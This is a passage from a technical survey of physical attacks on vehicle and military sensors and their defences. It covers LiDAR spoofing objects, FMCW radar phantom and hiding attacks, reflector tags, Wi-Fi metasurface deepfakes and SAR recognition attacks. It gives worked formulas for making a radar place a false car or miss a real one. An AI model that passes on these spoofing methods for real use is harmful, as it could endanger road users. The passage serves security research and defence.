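A physical object's shape limits what an attacker can do with it. Software can add, delete or move individual points, but a real object only returns points from surfaces the laser hits, and it blocks whatever lies behind it. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) criticises many earlier attacks because nobody could reproduce their points with a real object. In the paper's own test, a 3D-printed object designed in simulation misled a detector that used a real LiDAR on a small car.

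*OBJVanish* (2025) reports that changing the properties of a single object did not produce an attack that worked across detectors, while combinations of objects affected most of them. Its method generates combinations of a person and objects that hide the person, and the researchers tested these in simulation and with real LiDARs. Jin and colleagues mention studies in which the position of the added points mattered more than the object's shape, so ordinary objects in the right places could hide a target. The objects have to stay near the person or vehicle they hide, so they are a limited threat to passing traffic, but they could help someone who wants to avoid detection. Researchers have designed other objects to mislead a LiDAR and a camera together.

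### Recovering echoes from the full waveform

Software that checks a point cloud for spoofing can flag an attack, but it cannot restore an echo that the sensor has discarded. Yoshida and colleagues avoid this problem by using the full waveform, the record of how much light reached the receiver at each moment. A LiDAR normally extracts one peak from this record and deletes the rest. Under a high-frequency attack, the real echo often remains in the waveform as a smaller peak.

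Many LiDARs fire several lasers at once and detect the returns with several receivers, so a defence can compare the receivers' recordings to separate an attacker's pulses from real echoes. The attacker's beam is wider than the LiDAR by the time it arrives, so every receiver records the same attack pulses. The echoes differ because each laser hits a different spot. Suppose two receivers both record strong peaks at 120, 400 and 700 nanoseconds. One also records a weak peak at 133 nanoseconds, and the other records one at 300. The shared peaks probably come from the attacker, and the other two are echoes from objects at 20 and 45 metres.

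In simulation, subtracting the average waveform from each receiver's record recovered less than half of the points and left many false ones. Yoshida and colleagues instead trained a neural network to label each part of the waveform as background, echo or attack. A program then removes the attack pulses and takes the highest remaining peak. With at least four lasers firing together, this put 82 to 90 percent of points within half a metre of their true position. With only one laser firing at a time, and so no other receivers to compare, it still recovered about 70 percent of points, but on one of the two datasets the detectors' mAP stayed below 1 percent.

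The team trained the network only on simulated attacks and tested it on a LiDAR they had built with a manufacturer. The sensor used 96 lasers at a time. The high-frequency attack reduced the mAP of three detectors to less than 1 percent. In stationary scenes, the defence restored it to between 49.8 and 69.4 percent, slightly above the results without an attack. With the best detector, the defence recovered 92 percent of the vehicles hidden by the attack in stationary scenes and 73 percent in driving scenes, at speeds up to 30.5 kilometres per hour.

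The defence assumes that an attacker cannot send different pulses to receivers listening at the same time. Yoshida and colleagues argue that the attacker would have to aim several beams, each at most a millimetre wide, at a moving LiDAR from up to 100 metres away. The assumption seems safe at that distance but is less certain for an attacker next to a stationary car.

The team did not measure how often the network produces false objects while the vehicle is driving. They suggest switching the network on only when a separate program detects an attack. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which deals with LiDAR attacks on a vehicle's estimate of its own position, notes another obstacle: commercial LiDARs typically do not provide access to the waveform. Yoshida and colleagues believe that most LiDARs record the necessary data internally, in which case manufacturers would have to make it available.

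### A fingerprint in time and strength

Nonaka and colleagues designed a LiDAR chip that aims to reject false pulses before they become points. Like existing fingerprinted sensors, it is meant to send pairs of pulses with a random gap, but it also varies how strong the first pulse is compared with the second. The receiver accepts a pair only if

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

where Δt is the gap that the LiDAR sent, r is the ratio of the two strengths, Δt′ and r′ are the values it measures in the returning light, and τ and ε are the errors it allows.

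The ratio between the pulses' strengths stays the same in the echo because both pulses follow the same path and lose the same share of their light. If the LiDAR sends pulses with strengths of 5 and 3, and a thousandth of the light returns, the echo has strengths of 0.005 and 0.003 and the ratio is still 1.67. Two equally strong attack pulses have a ratio of 1, so the chip would reject them even if the gap between them matched. An attacker could vary the strengths at random, but would then need to match both the gap and the ratio. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of matching, both would match in only one attempt in a hundred. Checking the ratio adds this protection without requiring more pulses, which matters because of the limits on laser power.

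In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the new check raised the share of correct measurements under the high-frequency attack from zero to 73 percent. The team scanned the scene twice with different laser strengths, recorded the data and applied the check afterwards, rather than having the chip do it during the test. They have not yet shown that the chip can send varied pairs and check them in real time.

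The design assumes an attacker who can send pulses of any timing and strength and may know how the defence works, but cannot predict the random values for each measurement. Nonaka and colleagues did not test the adaptive attack that had defeated fingerprints based on timing alone. A very strong beam might also overload the receiver and make the measured ratio unreliable. A relay attack remains possible because a copy of the LiDAR's own pulses can keep both the gap and the ratio, though the attack can only create points farther away than the attacker. The team mentions that frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) LiDAR, a more expensive type, resists ordinary laser interference because it responds mainly to light that matches its own laser wave.

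## False echoes in radar

Radar works in fog, rain and darkness, when cameras and LiDARs often fail. Most car radars send out a continuous wave and calculate distance from the frequency of its echo. An attacker who returns this wave at a slightly different frequency can make an object appear closer than it is, which simply sending back a LiDAR's pulse cannot do.

### Distance from a frequency difference

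A frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar transmits chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily. While a chirp travels to an object and back, the frequency of the outgoing signal keeps rising. The radar mixes the echo with the outgoing signal and measures the difference between their frequencies, called the beat frequency. The distance to the object is

R = c · f / (2S)

where c is the speed of light, f is the beat frequency and S is the slope of the chirp, meaning how fast its frequency rises. Suppose the slope is 30 megahertz per microsecond. An echo from a car 10 metres away returns after about 67 nanoseconds, and in that time the outgoing frequency rises by 2 megahertz. If an attacker lowers the frequency of a returned chirp by another 2 megahertz, the object appears 10 metres farther away. If they raise it by 2 megahertz, the object appears 10 metres nearer.

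A single chirp is too short to measure velocity, so the radar compares the phase of the echoes (the position of the wave within its cycle) from one chirp to the next:

v = φ · λ / (4π · T)

Here φ is the change in phase, λ is the wavelength and T is the time between chirps. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radars, the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres. If the radar starts a chirp every 20 microseconds, a car approaching at 10 metres per second moves 0.2 millimetres between chirps. The round trip shortens by 0.4 millimetres, so the phase changes by about a tenth of a cycle. The radar finds an object's direction similarly, by comparing the phase at several antennas.

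Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, describe how radar software usually identifies objects from echoes. The software arranges the echoes in a grid, with distance along one axis and velocity along the other. It marks the cells where the signal is much stronger than in the surrounding cells, then groups the marked cells into objects. Some newer systems instead give a neural network a grid of distance and angle.

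### Jamming, gates and copies

Noise jamming, the oldest attack on radar, drowns the echo in random radio energy. *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) points out that jamming is easy to detect because the radar stops working normally. Jamming also becomes less effective at short range, because the jammer's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square of the distance, while the echo travels both ways and weakens with the fourth power. An aircraft hiding in its own noise therefore becomes visible again when it gets close enough, which is called burn-through.

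Deceptive jamming gives the attacker more control. A radar tracking one aircraft accepts echoes only during a short time window, called the range gate, which moves with the aircraft. In range-gate pull-off, a jammer on the aircraft first sends back a copy of each pulse, timed to coincide with the echo but stronger. It then delays each copy slightly more than the last, and the window follows the copies. At a delay of 2 microseconds, the radar is tracking a point 300 metres beyond the aircraft. The jammer then switches off, leaving the window empty, and the radar has to search for the aircraft again. Velocity-gate pull-off does the same to a radar that tracks a target by its Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes. The jammer gradually changes the frequency of the copies instead of their delay.

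Both techniques need accurate copies of the radar's signal, which modern jammers make with digital radio frequency memory (DRFM). This equipment samples the signal, stores it and retransmits it with a different delay, frequency or strength. Because the copy preserves the phase of the original, the radar's processing strengthens it as it would a real echo, whereas random noise mostly averages out. The equipment can also send many copies of one pulse, each appearing as a separate target. As with LiDAR, an attacker who wants a false target nearer than the jammer has to predict the next pulse.

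All of these techniques falsify the measurement itself, so better software for labelling objects does not help if the radar has recorded a convincing echo in the wrong place.

### Returning the radar's own chirp

Early attacks on car radars transmitted imitation chirps, which had to start at almost exactly the same time as the real ones. Hunt and colleagues calculate that an error of 20 nanoseconds moves the false object by 3 metres. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) used a single rogue radar to fake distance and velocity together, so that the false object moved like a real vehicle. According to Vennam and colleagues, however, Komissarov and Wool connected the attacker to the victim by cable. In *Who is in Control?*, Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) placed attackers beside the road with no physical connection to the radar, but assumed that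 the attackers already knew the details of its signal. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (Ordean and Garcia, 2022) reported fully wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars at 76 to 78 gigahertz, including some that created several moving false objects at chosen angles.

Vennam and colleagues removed the need for precise timing by sending the radar's own signal back. Their device receives each chirp, shifts its frequency, amplifies it and returns it at once. This resembles DRFM but does not require storing the signal. If the attacker is 40 metres away and the chirp's slope is 30 megahertz per microsecond, raising the frequency by 6 megahertz makes the attacker's vehicle appear 10 metres away. The right shift depends on the slope, so the device first estimates the slope from the chirps it receives.

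The shift also changes the phase from one chirp to the next, so an attacker who considered only distance would give the false object an arbitrary velocity. To control both, Vennam and colleagues adjust the frequency a second time, by a much smaller amount. Because phase repeats after a full cycle, this adjustment can produce any velocity the radar can report. For a radar that starts a chirp every 20 microseconds, as in the example above, it changes the false object's apparent distance by at most 25 centimetres.

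The team tested the device outdoors against a commercial 24-gigahertz radar. With the radar and the attacker standing 30 metres apart, they made the attacker's vehicle appear to rush towards the radar. In another test, they mounted the radar on a moving car and added 30 metres to the distance and 2 metres per second to the velocity it measured. They report a median "success rate" of 98.23 percent for distance, which measures accuracy rather than the share of attacks that worked. The median error was therefore about 1.8 percent for distance, or 54 centimetres for a shift of 30 metres, and about 2.7 percent for velocity.

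These results show precise control over the radar's measurements. They are weaker evidence of how a car would respond, because the team did not connect the radar to a braking system.

### Hiding a car behind a raised threshold

Hunt and colleagues designed a system to remove real objects as well as add false ones, without knowing the radar's settings in advance. It receives a few frames (groups of chirps that the radar processes together), estimates the slope and timing of the chirps, and predicts when the next frame will start. It can then imitate the chirps to create a phantom or send interference that hides a real object. A "translation" attack does both, so the radar stops detecting a vehicle in one place and reports one somewhere else. This resembles gate pull-off, but the false object does not have to start at the real one's position.

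An attacker can hide an object by exploiting the way the radar separates echoes from noise. A common detector sets a threshold for each cell by multiplying the average signal in the surrounding cells by a fixed factor. This keeps the rate of false alarms roughly constant when the background gets noisier. If the surrounding cells average 1 unit, the factor is 10 and a car produces a signal of 50, the threshold is 10 and the radar detects the car. If the attacker raises the surrounding average to 8 and adds a similar amount to the car's own cell, the threshold rises to 80 but the signal in the car's cell rises to only about 57, so the radar no longer detects the car even though its echo is as strong as before.

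Unlike gate pull-off, this attack targets a simple statistical rule in the software. The true echo is still in the data. Hunt and colleagues expect the attack would also work on detectors that rank the surrounding cells instead of averaging them, but they did not test this.

The researchers simulated car radars at 77 gigahertz because equipment for attacking real ones was too expensive. In simulations of a long-range and a short-range radar, over 90 percent of the attack frames succeeded. Of these, 90 percent placed the phantom object within about 1.3 metres of the intended distance. For the hiding attack, they simulated an attacker 75 metres from the radar. Detection fell steeply for objects more than about 25 metres away, roughly the distance at which the attacker's signal and the object's echo were equally strong.

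At 25 metres, half that distance, the echo would be 16 times as strong, so burn-through would make the car much harder to hide. But that may be too late, because a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour needs about 28 metres to react and stop. A stronger or closer transmitter could hide the car for longer.

Hunt and colleagues also built a working attacker and victim radar, but at 1.5 gigahertz. This radar could separate objects only if they were at least about 6 metres apart, and 90 percent of the phantoms fell within 9.67 metres of the intended distance. A simulation of the same equipment had predicted slightly larger distance errors, which gives some support to the 77-gigahertz simulations. The velocity errors were larger than predicted.

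In one outdoor test, a car drove away from the stationary radar at about 9 metres per second. The radar lost the car as soon as the attack started, when the car was 50 metres away. In another test, the attacker's equipment was in the boot of a car pulling away from a slower car that carried the radar, but the radar showed the attacker's car approaching. The team processed the radar's recordings afterwards, so again no vehicle reacted to the false data. They describe their attack as the first to remove real objects, although Ordean and Garcia had already reported using noise to do this.

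### Reflectors and absorbers

An attacker can also change a radar echo without transmitting anything. *MetaWave* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes tags that absorb radio waves, reflect them strongly or let through only waves that vibrate in one direction. An absorbing tag can hide an obstacle, while a reflecting tag can create a false one or overwhelm the echo of something nearby. The attacker needs to know the radar's frequency band but not its software. A simulator predicts how a tag will change the echo, and a program adjusts the tag's material, pattern, size and position to get the desired measurement.

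The team tested the tags in simulation and in 20 real environments. They report success rates of 97 percent for false distances, 96 percent for false angles and 91 percent for false speeds. They call these the highest rates in the paper's summary but averages in its introduction, so it is unclear how well a typical tag works. The absorbing material is rated for 18 to 40 gigahertz, well below the 76 to 81 gigahertz of newer car radars, so the hiding results may not apply to them. Hunt and colleagues add that each tag has to suit one radar, place and purpose, and that the attacker can't move the false object during the attack.

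These tags change the measurements of distance, angle and speed, whatever software processes them. In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) instead used passive reflectors to target a neural network that detects cars and pedestrians from patterns in grids of distance and angle, taken at several consecutive moments. The team found that the network depends heavily on the relative strength of the echoes from different parts of a car. They changed these strengths by attaching objects covered in small metal tiles, each tilted at a different angle.

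A metal tile sends most of the radio energy in one direction, so tilting it changes how much returns to the radar. The team models the amplitude of the echo as

A_r = ε · A_i · exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

where A_i is the amplitude of the incoming wave, ε depends on the tile's material and area, σ describes how widely the material scatters the wave, and θ is the angle between the strongest reflection and the direction of the radar. If σ is 10 degrees, a tile that is off by 20 degrees returns only about 14 percent of the amplitude it would return if the reflection pointed straight at the radar. A program searches for tile angles, along with the number, size and position of the objects, that make the network miss the car.

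In physical tests, two such objects disguised as car signs hid the vehicle with a 93 percent success rate as the radar approached. The objects act as a physical adversarial example, comparable to a printed patch on a person. The radar accurately measures the altered car, but the network no longer recognises the pattern as a car.

TileMask also tested earlier spoofing methods, which changed the radar's raw measurements but did not reliably fool the neural network. Cao and colleagues had a similar problem with LiDAR when Apollo did not report their false points as obstacles. The main mmSpoof and MadRadar results come from radars with conventional processing, so they don't establish that the same phantoms would fool a neural network.

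### Classifiers of movement and point clouds

Radar classifiers can also identify people and their activities by movement. A walking person's arms and legs move at different speeds from the torso, and each adds its own small Doppler shift. These shifts form a pattern called a micro-Doppler signature. *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals* (2025) targeted a neural network that treats these signatures as images and classifies them. Under attack, the network's accuracy was low for nearly every activity. It failed completely on a single pedestrian or cyclist but did better with two cyclists together.

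Other classifiers work from a radar point cloud, which contains only the detections that passed the threshold. A small change to the radio signal may have no effect on these classifiers if it doesn't move any detections or change which ones pass the threshold. The attacker has to add, remove or move whole points, as the MadRadar attack does. Radar clouds are usually much sparser than LiDAR clouds, so a few changed points could make a large difference to a classifier, but they could also be easier to notice.

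Attacks that use small perturbations are better suited to networks that receive the signal before any threshold is applied. Wi-Fi devices, for example, constantly measure how walls, objects and people affect their signals, and software can use these measurements to detect movement or breathing. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which small perturbations to Wi-Fi measurements misled a gesture classifier.

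Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, used a metasurface to attack Wi-Fi sensing without looking for a weakness in the classifier. A metasurface is a flat panel of many small reflectors that a computer can switch between two states. A neural network learns how the panel's settings affect the Wi-Fi signal, and a program then searches for a sequence of settings that reproduces a recording of a real event, such as a person walking.

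Kortz and colleagues call the result a physical deepfake. Unlike an adversarial example, it does not rely on the classifier making a mistake. It has to meet a different condition:

D(M_fake, M_target) ≤ δ

where M_fake is the measurement during the attack, M_target is the measurement that the imitated event would produce, D is the difference between them and δ is a tolerance that depends on the sensor's quality. If the difference is small enough, even a perfect classifier would be fooled, because the sensor has recorded what it would record during the real event. Earlier metasurface attacks changed only one feature, such as the Doppler shift, and left other parts of the signal implausible.

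In one test, a classifier trained only on genuine recordings gave the fakes the intended label 58 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The attacker could not read the victim's measurements, so estimated them with an eavesdropping antenna. Another version used signal reports that Wi-Fi devices send unencrypted to fool three published methods of measuring breathing. The attacker needs access to the room to place the panel, and the method assumes that nobody moves there during the attack. Deceiving a car's radar in traffic would be considerably harder because the surroundings change constantly.

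### What random chirps and consistency checks can stop

The most direct defence is to make the chirps unpredictable. When Hunt and colleagues varied the start of each frame by about a microsecond, their phantoms no longer appeared in the right place, since a timing error of that size moves a false object by 150 metres. However, their attack system could detect the random timing and spread its interference over about 1,000 metres, which still hid the real car but could not create a convincing phantom. In 2023 they noted that no commercial radar of this type supported such randomisation.

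Frequency hopping, in which the radar jumps unpredictably between frequencies, also stops an attacker who transmits prepared chirps. Vennam and colleagues argue that it would not stop their device, because the signal the device returns contains the same jumps. A radar can also stop transmitting briefly and listen for signals that should not be there, but this check fails against their device, which has nothing to return during the pause.

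Changing the slope with every chirp is more effective against a fixed frequency shift. A shift of 2 megahertz moves an object by 10 metres at a slope of 30 megahertz per microsecond, but by only 7.5 metres at a slope of 40. A real object stays at the same distance whatever the slope. Vennam and colleagues accept that this would defeat their attack if the slope changed faster than they could measure it, but it would make the radar's processing much more complex. It would also not stop an attacker who delays the chirp instead of shifting its frequency, because a delay adds the same distance at every slope. However, a delay can only make an object seem farther away.

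A radar can also check whether its measurements agree. If an object's distance falls from 40 to 30 metres in half a second, its measured velocity should be about 20 metres per second towards the radar. This check catches a simple form of gate pull-off that changes the delay but not the Doppler shift. It is unlikely to catch the attacks by Komissarov and Wool or by Vennam and colleagues, which control distance and velocity together. The radar can also check signal strength, because an echo should become 16 times as strong when the distance halves, but the mmSpoof device can adjust the strength of its signal to match.

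Angle is harder for a single attacker to fake. The phantoms in both *mmSpoof* and *MadRadar* always appear in the attacker's direction, so an attacker in the next lane can't place one directly ahead of the victim. Checking the angle fails if the attacker is already in front, which is the obvious position for causing an emergency stop. It may also fail against the attacks by Ordean and Garcia and by Chen and colleagues, which can produce false angles.

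A second radar in another frequency band should detect every real object in the same place, so a phantom that appears in only one band is suspicious. Vennam and colleagues acknowledge that their 24-gigahertz device would not affect a 77-gigahertz radar. An attacker could transmit in both bands, but that would cost more. A metal reflector works across a wide range of frequencies, so it can appear in both bands without modification. It also returns the radar's own chirps with their random timing and slope intact, so a car needs another way to identify it, such as a camera.

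## Radar images and automatic target recognition

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes gathered along a flight path into an image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud and smoke. Its images are hard to read without training, so armed forces have good reason to use automatic target recognition software to label vehicles. Researchers have made such software mislabel most vehicles, but so far only in simulation.

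### How a flight path becomes an antenna

A SAR looks sideways from an aircraft or satellite and sends out chirps as it moves. The delay of each echo gives the distance. Two objects show up separately if their distances differ by at least about

c / (2B)

where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies the chirp covers. With 591 megahertz, the limit is about 25 centimetres.

Distance alone doesn't show where an object lies along the direction of flight. At a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, the beam from an antenna 1 metre long is about 150 metres wide at a range of 5 kilometres, and an echo could come from anywhere across it. The radar solves this by moving. Its distance to each point on the ground changes during the flight, so the phase of the echo changes in a pattern that depends on where the point is. For each point, the software works out the expected pattern, corrects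 the phases to match and adds up the echoes. Echoes from that point reinforce each other, while echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel. The smallest separation the radar can resolve along the flight path is then about

λ · R / (2L)

where λ is the wavelength, R is the range and L is the length of the path. In this example, a resolution of 30 centimetres takes a path of about 260 metres.

Adding echoes with different phases also makes the image grainy, an effect called speckle. A pixel of grass contains echoes from many blades and stones. Two equal echoes double the amplitude if they arrive in step and cancel if they arrive half a cycle apart, so in the same field one pixel can be bright and its neighbour dark.

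Vehicles also look unfamiliar in radar images. A sloping metal panel reflects the radar's energy away and looks dark, while surfaces that meet at right angles send it straight back and look bright. A tank therefore appears as a group of bright points on the side facing the radar, with a shadow behind, and the points change with the viewing angle. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles, produces an especially bright point. Zhang and colleagues at RAND note that one only 30 centimetres wide can return as much energy as an ordinary object of hundreds of square metres.

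### What a 99 percent score measures

Most research on SAR target recognition uses MSTAR, a set of images that two US military research agencies collected in the 1990s. It covers ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and labels images taken from 15 degrees. Networks now label about 99 percent of the test images correctly.

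This is much easier than the task in the field. Each image is a small crop with the vehicle near the centre, so the network doesn't have to find it, and the training and test angles differ by only two degrees. All the images of one vehicle type also show the same physical scene. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports that properties of the background differ between vehicle types but match between training and test images, so a network can learn to identify the vehicle type from the background.

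*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how much recognition depends on the vehicle and how much on its surroundings by blacking out one or the other in both training and testing. The study also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene.

| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
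| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In new scenes, the background had become misleading, but removing it recovered only 8 percentage points, so most of the fall must have other causes. One may be the ground close to the vehicle, some of which remained in the "vehicle only" images. A network trained on about 180,000 SAR images instead of photographs relied on the background even more.

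The viewing angle matters almost as much. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Gaps in the training data can also produce systematic errors. Shaya trained a network on all 40 vehicles at 15 degrees but only 30 of them at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, it correctly identified 9.0 percent of the images of the other ten, compared with 22.4 percent when no vehicle had training images at that angle. It misidentified 89.5 percent of their images as one of the 30 vehicles it had been trained on at that angle.

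An opponent might exploit these weaknesses just by parking vehicles on a type of ground missing from the training data. The background also makes attack experiments harder to interpret. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) describes "negative robustness", in which a network's output holds up when the vehicle is altered because the network relies mostly on the surroundings. Such a network would look secure on MSTAR but could fail against a different background.

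### From changed pixels to real reflectors

A digital attack changes the pixels of the finished image, so the attacker needs access to the computer or data link that handles it. An object on the ground can't produce an arbitrary pattern of pixels. Its echo spreads over several pixels in a shape that the radar determines, and the echo's brightness depends on the viewing angle. An object in a radar shadow returns no echo.

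*Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) describes two ways to make an attack physical. One is to recreate the digital pattern with a surface that changes electronically how it reflects radar. The other uses a scattering-centre model, which treats an object's echo as the sum of echoes from a limited number of points. Each point has a position, a strength and other physical properties. The attacker can then add a few points and calculate the result:

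new image ≈ original image + image of the added points

An early version, *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), searched for points on the vehicle and in its shadow, although a real reflector in the shadow would have no effect. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) instead simulated objects placed near the vehicle. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) changed the scattering properties of the vehicle itself and used simulated images for both training and testing. Its attacks transferred modestly to other models. With three added points, the average success rate against three target models was 26.25 percent, and a method designed to improve transfer raised it to 35.25 percent.

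These attacks generally assumed the attacker knew which direction the radar would look from. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) removed this assumption by simulating reflectors that faced different directions, so that at least one would be visible as the radar's direction changed. A search program then adjusted the reflectors' positions and angles to raise the network's average loss over many views, much as Athalye and colleagues did for the 3D-printed turtle. The table gives the share of MSTAR images, out of those the network originally labelled correctly, that it mislabelled once the simulated reflectors were added.

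| Simulated reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing angle | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| One, optimised | Exact angle | Up to 99.2% |
| One, optimised | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| Three, optimised | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four, random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Four, optimised | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimised | Nothing | 82.2% |

These are white-box results. The four-reflector design also fooled a second network, AlexNet, 76.9 percent of the time, but designs made on other networks transferred less well.

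The simulation left out several effects that could weaken a real attack, including the vehicle blocking the radar's view of a reflector and radio waves bouncing between the two. MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so the team had to choose the reflectors' peak brightness, which they set at half the average brightness of the vehicles' strongest points. An attacker would also have to know the radar's specifications, place the reflectors precisely and realign them whenever the vehicle moved.

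The formula for a single reflector agrees well with measurements, but Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on SAR target recognition. All the success rates above therefore come from simulation rather than from tests in a radar chamber or from an aircraft.

Tests of defences have similar limits. *ARMOR* (2026) trains networks on attacked images, but it measures robustness against changed pixels, which may be a poor guide to robustness against real reflectors. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) generates views of the vehicle from other angles and combines the network's answers. On MSTAR, this worked better than the more common method of adding random noise, both with and without an attack. It might help against a reflector that fools the network from only one direction, but Lemeire and colleagues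 designed theirs to work from many.

### RAND's corner-reflector simulation

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested reflectors on a harder task, in which the software had to find vehicles as well as label them. They lacked the computing power to simulate whole scenes, so they used images of MSTAR vehicles pasted onto larger radar scenes. They trained a RetinaNet detector on these images and then added the simulated echo of a corner reflector 30 centimetres wide.

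| Test condition | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors placed at random in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

The team also looked for the best positions for three reflectors. A published search method got stuck on poor solutions, so they tried every position on a few images. The reflectors did the most damage when they were close together near one vehicle.

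In the simulation, the team calculated the reflector's echo for a Ku-band radar, but MSTAR's radar used the X band, which has a longer wavelength. A corner reflector returns a stronger echo at shorter wavelengths, so the simulated reflectors may have been too bright for these images.

Zhang and colleagues call reflectors a poor tactic because retraining removes their effect. Their bright spots also attract attention, and an analyst might send a drone with a camera to investigate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that target recognition software does not appear to add weaknesses that an enemy would exploit in practice.

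The retraining result is less reassuring than it looks because the detector was trained and tested on reflectors at the centre of vehicles, and a real attacker could move them. In simulations by Lemeire and colleagues, placement made a large difference. Part of the gap between 7.4 and 69.1 percent may arise because the random reflectors also had random tilts, which would have made some of them dimmer. But when the team fixed every reflector's orientation and optimised only the positions, the attack still succeeded 59.8 percent of the time. This suggests a weakness in the network itself, although it leads to a wrong label and not necessarily to a missed vehicle. An analyst looking at the image would still find the bright points.

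RAND did not test reflectors large enough to cover a vehicle's echo completely, though the team expects they would work. Zhang and colleagues discount them because such an attack is not mobile. RAND also did not test active transmitters, such as jammers with digital radio frequency memory (DRFM), which can add false content anywhere in the image if they track the radar accurately enough. The team expects transmitters to fool people as well as software, so it doesn't count them as a new weakness caused by AI. That reasoning is sound if the software is as hard to fool as an analyst. But if a transmitter needed less power or less accurate tracking to fool the software, AI would have made the attack easier. RAND's experiment can't rule this out because it used only small passive reflectors.

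### False images in close-range scanners

*Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (Dorje, Madden and colleagues, 2026) examines active transmission against a much smaller kind of radar imager, which airport body scanners use to find objects under clothing. In the team's laboratory version, a sensor moved across an area 25 centimetres square, and software combined the echoes in the same way as SAR. The attacker transmits a signal into the receiver during the scan, which makes the reconstructed image false. The false image would mislead a person looking at the screen as well as any recognition software.

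The attacker can calculate how each change to the signal alters the image, and so can optimise the signal much like a printed patch. The team tested ten reconstruction algorithms, five classical and five based on machine learning. The team tried either to hide an object by producing a blank image or to replace it with another object in the image. The table gives average similarity scores, where 1 means two images match.

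| Algorithms | Attack | Similarity to true image | Similarity to attacker's image | Attack power relative to the scanner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Hide | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Machine learning | Hide | 0.18 | 0.57 | 4.6 |
| Classical | Replace | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Machine learning | Replace | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.5 |

The machine-learning algorithms were harder to fool and required a more powerful attack. When the team limited the attack to a tenth of the scanner's power, hiding an object still worked well against some classical algorithms, but the machine-learning ones produced more accurate images. The comparison is not quite fair, because three of the five machine-learning algorithms had been trained only on simulated data and worked only on such data.

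The team simulated the attacks using signals it had recorded with real radar sensors. A live attack would have to match the scanner's timing and frequency very closely, which cheap hardware can't do, and even recording a usable attack signal often took many attempts. The attacker also needs to know the scanner's positions, timing and signals, and what its receiver picks up. Sending signals with random strengths and phases requires less knowledge. At ten times the scanner's power, these signals made the true object disappear from the image, but a blank scan would probably make an operator suspicious.

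These results support RAND's view that the radar can be a weaker point than the neural network. They are limited evidence about transmitters aimed at aircraft or satellites, because the object in the laboratory was only about 23 centimetres from the sensor. Dorje and colleagues suggest varying the scanner's signal unpredictably, checking whether echoes from different positions agree, and adding a second sensor, but have not tested these defences.

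## Neural networks that classify radio signals

Some neural networks label a radio signal directly, without first turning it into an image or a list of positions. They can recognise how a transmission encodes its data, tell one transmitter from another, or detect a drone by the radio link that controls it. An attacker can fool them by adding a perturbation, a signal much weaker than the one it disguises. But most of the evidence comes from simulations, and the perturbation often loses its effect as it travels through the air.

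### What the networks do

A radio sends data by changing the strength, phase or frequency of a wave, and the scheme it uses is called its modulation. BPSK, one of the simplest, switches between two opposite phases. QPSK uses four phases, and 16QAM uses 16 combinations of phase and strength. A receiver that intercepts an unknown signal has to identify the modulation before it can decode the message.

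The receiver describes the wave at each moment with two numbers, the in-phase value I and the quadrature value Q. The strength of the wave is √(I² + Q²), and its phase is the angle whose tangent is Q/I. If I is 0.6 and Q is 0.8, the strength is 1 and the phase is about 53 degrees. Many experiments use RML2016.10a, a set of 220,000 simulated signals with 11 types of modulation. Each signal consists of 128 pairs of I and Q values, so the network's input is 256 numbers.

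Neural networks can identify individual transmitters by small manufacturing flaws, such as an oscillator that runs slightly off its nominal frequency. These flaws don't affect the message, but they distort the wave differently from device to device. A receiver can use the distortion to check whether a message comes from a trusted device.

In "cognitive" electronic warfare, a system labels an enemy's signals and chooses its own response, such as a type of jamming. A wrong label could make it choose the wrong countermeasure. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) describes a US Air Force contract for software that identifies radar signals missing from existing threat libraries. Some cognitive tools had reached testing by December 2025, but none was in full operational use. The attacks described below targeted communication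 signals, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers for radars or drone links.

### Weaker than the signal

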